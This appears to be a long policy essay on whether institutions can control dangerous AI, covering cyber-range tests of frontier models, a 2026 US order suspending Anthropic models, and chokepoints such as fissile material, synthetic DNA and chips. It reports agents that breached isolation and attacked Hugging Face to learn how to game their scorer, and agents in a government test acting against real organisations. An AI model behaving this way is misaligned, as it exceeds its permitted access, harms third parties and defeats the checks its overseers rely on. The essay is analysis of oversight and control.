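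Nobody has measured the gap, and the 14 points are only an illustration. Researchers can look for *h* by testing models in simulations, but they cannot safely look for *e* that way, because an experiment that found it would be one in which the AI escaped. The Epoch index may also measure both thresholds poorly, since it combines many benchmarks and a dangerous skill can improve much faster than the average.

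Both thresholds can also move. If companies fix the flaws in their software, an AI has to be more capable to do serious damage, so *h* rises. The threshold *e* is higher for a government that already has legal authority and knows which company to call than for one that must pass a law first. It also depends on who holds the model, because an institution may be able to stop a company but not a foreign army running the same model.

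### Evidence that current models are past the harm threshold

OpenAI has published its own harm threshold for cyberattacks, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

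The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for such abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a weak path for models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy left no deliberate way in and followed many of the best practices for defending a network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

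| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

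The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

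The lack of defenders and the setup error weaken the evidence about *h* more than the other conditions do. Disabling the safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, because safeguards are a form of control. If the safeguards hold, the model is dangerous but under control, which contradicts the argument's claim that no such model can exist.

A test on real software and hardware gives a more mixed picture. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra is therefore far from able to break into everything, but an attacker doesn't need it to, because there are many targets to choose from and attempts are cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000.

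AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, had already broken into a real company that summer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The developers had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

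The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident. Nobody had asked them to carry out the attack, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or check its account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

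These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a more persistent model that OpenAI had not released. The investigators found that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing one model on its own can therefore miss what hundreds of copies achieve together.

The break-in is also some evidence for premise 3, because for several days OpenAI did not control what its agents were doing. But the agents depended on computers that OpenAI ran. The attack began to fade on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended and they had learned little about the scorer from the intrusion. OpenAI has also described a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which the three investigators did not examine.

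Government testers have had a similar problem. Agents in a routine cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to a report listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

Together, these results put current models past *h* for cyberattacks, at least when their safeguards are off or fail. Whether they are also past *e* depends on whether an institution can still stop them. The US government tried to stop Mythos 5 in June.

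### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The following week Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a limited version of the more capable Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because it feared the model would help attackers.

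Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. By 10:29 that evening, the Associated Press was reporting that the models were offline, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had complied within just over five hours of receiving the letter, and less than a week after Fable's public release.

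Anthropic said the government's letter cited national security without specifying the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, these safeguards limited Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

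The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce often sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

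Commerce relied on two existing powers, and neither was an easy fit:

- A regulation on exports for military intelligence covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to the citizens of every foreign country and did not say what military-intelligence use the models had.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It does not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

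Under the export rules, a company that releases technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it, even if nothing is sent abroad. But someone who uses Fable gets answers to questions and never sees the model's parameters or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

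Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a finished program, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

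In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky. The letter's text gave critics more to object to, and on 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

A rule from the Biden administration would have created an export category for the parameters of AI models, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. A year later the department had to stretch other powers to cover Fable, though the rescinded rule might have fitted the case better. Congress and earlier officials had written those other powers broadly, which let the department act within days but left it uncertain whether they covered the case at all.

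### Release on terms, and the licensing that followed

On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models".

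The last of these terms goes well beyond the jailbreak. The government had complained about two products, and without going to Congress it gained a say in the release of future models.

OpenAI soon held back a model without being ordered to. On 26 June it gave a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 instead of the open launch it had planned, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat, so OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

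The executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the President could not have created such a requirement by executive order without an existing statute. The export rules provided a statutory basis of sorts, and companies now had reason to ask permission even though no law required it.

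The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but critics on the right described the system in much the same way. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had called the June order a disguised system of compulsory preapproval said events had confirmed this. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

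The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

### What the order refutes

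Mythos 5 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that no institution can control a dangerous AI. An institution took the model out of use in an evening, kept it out for two weeks, and then allowed it back in stages, under conditions.

The withdrawal of Mythos 5 would prove nothing about controlling dangerous AI if the model had never been dangerous, but the evidence suggests it was. Anthropic had restricted it because of what it could do in cyberattacks, the earlier Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated attack on a company, and AISI later found Mythos 5 attacking real targets without permission. Anthropic did say that the jailbreak was minor and that other models had similar weaknesses, but that judgement was about one way round the safeguards, not the model's capabilities.

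The government controlled Anthropic and not the AI, as a fatalist might object instead, but the fatalist's argument still fails. The people who run an AI are part of what institutions have to stop, and a model that its owner has switched off cannot hurt anyone. Premise 3 is therefore false of at least one present system, which puts *e* above *h* for a model of that kind. The size of the gap is still unknown, so such orders could work for a long time or soon stop working.

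The order was an easy test, partly because Anthropic obeyed at once and argued afterwards. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it followed a transparent process set by statute. A company that went to court first would have had respectable arguments, and if a judge had suspended the order, enforcement would have had to wait for the courts. Mythos 5 also ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and customers reached it over the internet, so Anthropic could switch it off for everyone.

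Commerce could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nor could it have expected a laboratory in Beijing to answer the same letter by evening. The order also did not test whether officials can stop an AI that resists, since nothing suggests that Mythos 5 tried to prevent its withdrawal. For a copied model, a rival state or an AI that works against its operators, *e* could be much lower than it was for Mythos 5.

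The order also covered only some of the stages at which an AI can do harm. It restricted release and use, but Anthropic could go on developing the models, and its American employees could still use them. The Hugging Face attack came from the same kind of unregulated internal work. OpenAI started the experiments that led to it on 8 July, the day Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. For twelve days, officials had limited which customers could use GPT-5.6. A check on release could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because they were OpenAI's own.

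### Fast action and good judgement

Acting quickly under an emergency power helps only if officials target the right models, and the public cannot tell whether they did in this case. The government did not publish any test results, any capability threshold that Mythos 5 had passed, or any reason why rival models with similar weaknesses stayed online. When it let the models return, it published no finding that they were safe. The public therefore does not know what removed the danger, if it was real, or whether customers around the world lost a product for more than two weeks because of a mistake.

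Officials may also have issued the order out of hostility to Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February, when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were not seriously alarmed by Fable and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but warns that a president with this power could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

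This raises the worry that the easiest way to make a government act quickly is to let it act without giving reasons, but it doesn't support the claim that a dangerous AI must be uncontrollable. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint as enormous power with no coherent framework for when to use it. Legislation is slow partly because it involves hearings and published evidence, which would have let outsiders judge the June order. An emergency power can be fast and still allow such scrutiny if officials publish the tests and the trigger level before any model reaches that level, and if courts can review an order while it is in force.

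The executive order of 2 June contained the start of such a system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a section that provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That would be an official estimate of *h*. Tech Policy Press recommends combining any such trigger with tests of dangerous capabilities, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. The framework was still secret in October, so developers could not find out where the government had set the threshold or whether their next model would cross it.

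## Control through scarce materials: nuclear weapons and synthetic DNA

An order like the one that withdrew Mythos 5 cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Institutions can avoid that problem by controlling a technology's inputs before anyone builds it. The best place to do this is a chokepoint, an input or step that the technology requires and few actors supply. Export controls on AI chips use this approach, which governments tried much earlier with the materials for nuclear weapons.

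A strong chokepoint meets four conditions:

- The input is necessary, so nobody can build the dangerous thing by existing methods without it.
- It has no ready substitute, so a buyer who cannot get it has no quick way round.
- It comes from few suppliers, so an institution has few companies or states to deal with.
- Outsiders can see or count it while people make, ship or store it.

An institution that controls a scarce input can constrain a technology even if it is slow and doesn't understand the newest science, because the input stays the same while designs change. The atomic bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tonnes each. Within about a decade American engineers had built a nuclear artillery shell, but it needed the same kind of material as the bombs. An inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how either weapon works. If an input takes years to make, the first warning can also come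 years before the harm, which gives institutions more time to notice, decide and enforce.

### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. The weapons in service today use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), in a chapter included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, call getting this material the most important and most difficult step in making a weapon. Mined uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that a bomb needs, and plutonium forms in reactors. Producing either bomb material in quantity takes large, specialised plants. The United States spent more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget on the sites that made the two materials, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

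Knowledge was much harder to control. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly all data on weapons and fissile material under government control, but Soviet spies had already obtained much of it, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret, that a bomb was possible. Rosenthal and Stern call secrecy and denial "waning assets", because countries industrialise and information spreads. But even with American designs, Soviet scientists had to find enough uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and they did not test a bomb until August 1949.

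### The Baruch Plan and its more modest successors

In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a new UN authority own every mine, refinery and plant involved in making fissile material. The authority would also supply fuel to national power stations, and license and inspect civilian nuclear sites. According to a compilation by AI Safety Fundamentals, no other proposal before diplomats at the time would have bound states so tightly. The compilation attributes support for the plan to fear of atomic war, the experience of the Second World War, and campaigning by atomic scientists.

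The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. His version added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

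Governments eventually built a system that lets countries keep their own mines and plants but controls what happens to the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It grew out of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, judges that this programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the present system of controls.

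The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968. Five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear technology, and every other member promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* reports that Argentina dismissed this bargain as "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members without weapons must open their nuclear sites to the IAEA. Nobody may export fissile material or specialised equipment to a state without weapons unless the IAEA can inspect its use there.

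In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions of sale. Rosenthal and Stern explain that they needed common conditions because buyers will go to a supplier that asks fewer questions than the rest.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, a quarter-century after the first bomb. Six states had nuclear weapons by then, and only four more have built them since. India, Pakistan and South Africa did so outside the treaty. North Korea, the only member ever to leave, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

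### How much the controls explain

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons." Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

The gap between forecast and outcome is poor evidence that the controls worked. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if the negotiations failed. He had also predicted during the 1960 election campaign that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By then China had become the fifth nuclear power. That forecast proved far too high before the NPT or the Suppliers Group existed, so at least part of the error came from overestimating how many governments wanted a bomb or could soon make one.

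Comparing treaty members with non-members raises a different difficulty, because the data don't show why each government joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes several possible reasons. Some governments never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by promising not to build one. Others wanted one but gave way to pressure from allies or offers of help with nuclear power. In some countries a later leader may have regretted the promise, but expelling the inspectors would have revealed the change of plan. All these governments appear in the data as members without weapons, and all have reason to say they never wanted any.

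Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in any one year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

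CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The matching works only if the measured circumstances capture how much a government wanted the bomb, which governments hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result. But of the thirteen quantitative studies they reviewed, only six found that membership was associated with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

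The estimate also measures the effect of joining the treaty, which is different from the effect of controlling materials. Membership brings inspections, but it also brings civilian technology and a public promise that is embarrassing to break. Export controls slow non-members too, and if those controls stopped some of them from trying to build weapons, comparing members with non-members would understate what material controls have achieved.

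Security guarantees are the best supported of the rival explanations. NATO members and Japan can rely on American protection, which removes much of the reason to build their own weapons. Cost is a weaker explanation, because the controls themselves add to the price of a bomb. Lack of interest probably explains why most countries have no nuclear weapons, since only about thirty are known to have seriously considered them, but it can't explain why about twenty of those thirty stopped.

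In some cases the guarantees and the controls worked together. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Washington had leverage because South Korea relied on American protection, and it knew when to use that leverage because South Korea had to buy something conspicuous years before it could have a bomb. Force ended the programmes in Iraq and Syria. Israel was able to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because producing plutonium requires a building that intelligence agencies can find.

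### The Khan network

The most serious known breach of these controls began in the early 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

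From the late 1980s Khan and a group of business partners also sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, and shipped them through companies in Dubai. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

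The network had operated for more than fifteen years by then. It got round the controls by dealing in equipment, which has many possible suppliers. Few companies can sell a complete enrichment plant, but many can make a metal part to a customer's drawing, and a customs officer may not recognise what the part is for. Centrifuge plants are also smaller and easier to hide than the plants that enriched uranium for the first American bombs. A slow institution therefore has to notice when new technology gives people another way to make the controlled input, and change its rules in response.

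The controls partly worked, even against the network. When Libya gave up its weapons program, it had bought designs and many parts but had no working enrichment plant and no bomb. Years of illegal purchases had not produced any of the fissile material it needed.

### Synthetic DNA as a chokepoint

Biologists now order DNA online by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. Nearly all of these orders are for ordinary research, including work on vaccines and cancer treatments. But a virus is little more than a short piece of genetic material in a protein shell, and a skilled person might use synthetic DNA to recreate a dangerous one without a natural sample.

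Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check an order in two ways before they ship it. Sequence screening compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Customer screening checks that the buyer is a real laboratory with a legitimate purpose. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports a comparison of DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. None looked as promising as DNA. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, shows what the buyer wants to make.

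Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but points out that people do not always need to synthesise DNA from scratch, because they can alter it in many other ways (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of a pandemic.

The number of suppliers is a bigger problem. About a dozen states can enrich uranium, whereas IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell DNA long enough to contain a gene. A third of these companies are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 700, including companies that sell only shorter pieces.

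Synthetic DNA has also become much cheaper. The researchers who synthesised the poliovirus genome in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, which let them make DNA on the premises without ordering it from a supplier.

### Whether companies stop dangerous orders

In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says the episode drew considerable attention to screening. In 2009, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily follow a common screening procedure.

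Estimates of how much the voluntary system covers differ widely, mainly because some measure market share and others count companies. An undated estimate from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) put the consortium members' share of the world market at about 80%. Zakaria and colleagues found that only 69 of the 700 or more suppliers could be publicly identified as screening, though some of the others may screen without advertising it.

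Consortium membership also did not reliably indicate what a company would ship. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 companies that received orders, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Experts disagreed about the methods of a 2025 study with similar aims, but IFP says several unpublished tests, run with extensive help from industry and governments, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate.

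Companies have little commercial reason to do better. Screening takes time and money, its benefits go to the public, and nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. A company that screens can lose customers to one that doesn't. Many suppliers have therefore asked governments to make screening compulsory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported that scientists, technologists and former White House officials made the same request in an open letter in June 2026.

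Researchers disagree about how much good partial screening does. Zakaria and colleagues think the risk still depends on the least careful suppliers, because buyers can go to them. IFP replies that screening also deters people, as long as they can't tell which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

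IFP's own model is less encouraging than the comparison with cars. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing in the model, and the benefits grow quickly only above 50–60%, which is why IFP sets a target of more than 80%. The results depend on assumptions about how attackers would behave, and there have been no real attacks to check them against. Still, they suggest that a voluntary system could improve for years without making anyone much safer, while a law covering a few large countries could make a substantial difference, since the United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA.

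### Dangerous sequences that are not on the list

Uranium inspectors can recognise the material they are looking for, but DNA screeners have to judge what a sequence would do, usually by comparing it with sequences known to be dangerous. AI protein-design tools make this harder because they can propose proteins that may work like a known toxin but have quite different sequences.

A team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tested whether screening programs could detect harmful proteins redesigned by AI (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). They used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran the corresponding sequences through four programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers to improve them. The updated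 programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The repair left about 3% of the most likely variants undetected, and Zakaria and colleagues report that some updated programs still performed much worse than others in later tests. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that screening for similar sequences is essential but no longer enough.

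The software makers fixed much of the problem quickly, without waiting for a legislature. But their updates protect the public only if DNA suppliers install them. A slower institution could require suppliers to use a screening program that has passed a current test, and leave the test to specialists who can revise it. The Montreal Protocol divided the work similarly by letting its members tighten limits without a new treaty.

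### The rules in 2026

The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but suppliers only had to declare their own compliance. An executive order in May 2025 called for a tougher replacement by that August. According to *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening*, the order also paused the existing scheme in the meantime. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

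NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use a program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to screen orders above a minimum length. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the system by posing as an attacker. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

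The rules take full effect in October 2027, 21 years after the newspaper bought its smallpox DNA. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack so far, so the delay has caused no known deaths. But governments had two decades of warning and responded mostly with advice.

The rules still do not cover privately funded laboratories or benchtop machines already in use. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require them to. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties, which the policy makes subject to available funding. As IFP warned in June, buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, but attackers can use a public list of companies that screen to learn which ones to avoid.

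Congress could close the largest gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers, regardless of who funds the purchase. Such a law would reach well beyond the United States, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American buyers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that those buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases. Funding rules have already had this effect on a small scale. At least one German supplier told IFP that it adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

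Other governments are moving at a similar pace. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms, and British guidance is voluntary. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and some of its other large suppliers belong to the international consortium.

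### Scoring the two materials

| Condition | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Strong: every nuclear weapon needs it | Moderate: most engineered pathogens need it, but there are other ways to alter DNA |
| No ready substitute | Strong: nobody has found one in eighty years | Moderate: few laboratories can match commercial gene-length DNA, but benchtop machines offer an alternative to ordering |
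| Few suppliers | Strong for the material, weaker for the parts of enrichment plants | Weak: about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA and more than 700 sell some kind |
| Visible or countable | Moderate to strong: inspectors can weigh the material, but states can hide small plants | Moderate: companies can record every order, but the danger depends on what the sequence does |

Synthetic DNA scores lower than fissile material on every condition, and its supplier score is likely to fall further as benchtop machines improve. A rule that covers most of the market could still stop or deter many attackers, but it would offer less protection than uranium controls, and for a shorter time.

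High scores on the four conditions do not guarantee control, because somebody must also want to control the material. In 1946, when only the United States had produced enough fissile material for a bomb, the material met the conditions better than it ever has since, yet the Baruch Plan still failed. Later controls suited the nuclear powers, which did not want more rivals. Governments have a weaker motive to control DNA. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) argues that biological weapons have traditionally worked badly on the battlefield, so states have shown limited interest in regulating the technologies that could produce them.

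## Computer chips as the point of control for AI

Building a frontier model requires researchers, data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Compute is the input that most resembles fissile material. Researchers can change employers, and anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but compute comes from specialised chips, which can't be copied that way. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them for months.

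Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide cap on the compute used in any one training run. They prefer a cap to tests of finished models because a regulator can count operations before a model exists, while tests can miss failures nobody has thought of. They accept that compute measures danger only indirectly. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

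Chips can be a point of control because someone has to buy them before a training run can start, and very few companies can make them. This is so even though, as Koonin objected, the run itself looks from the outside like a computer running a weather forecast.

### From lithography machine to data centre

The chain starts with machines that print circuits on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at around $200 million or more each. Chip factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use them to make processors that other companies design. TSMC or a contractor then packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Other firms build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to data centres.

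The shares below are for 2025. They come from the market researchers TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy and, for chip design, from Epoch AI.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1: ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication | 1: TSMC, far ahead of Samsung and Intel | about 70% of contract chipmaking, about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21%, 17% |
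| AI chip design | 1: Nvidia, ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD | about 60% of AI computing power |
| Cloud data centres | 3: Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% |

Control is easiest at the top of the chip supply chain and gets harder further down, where there are thousands of resellers and small cloud companies. Most of the companies at the top are outside the United States, so the US government relies partly on its allies to restrict their exports. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The US government also uses the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology.

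### Four years of export controls

| Date | Effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | tighter | China needs licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | tighter | a new measure of performance covers the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China |
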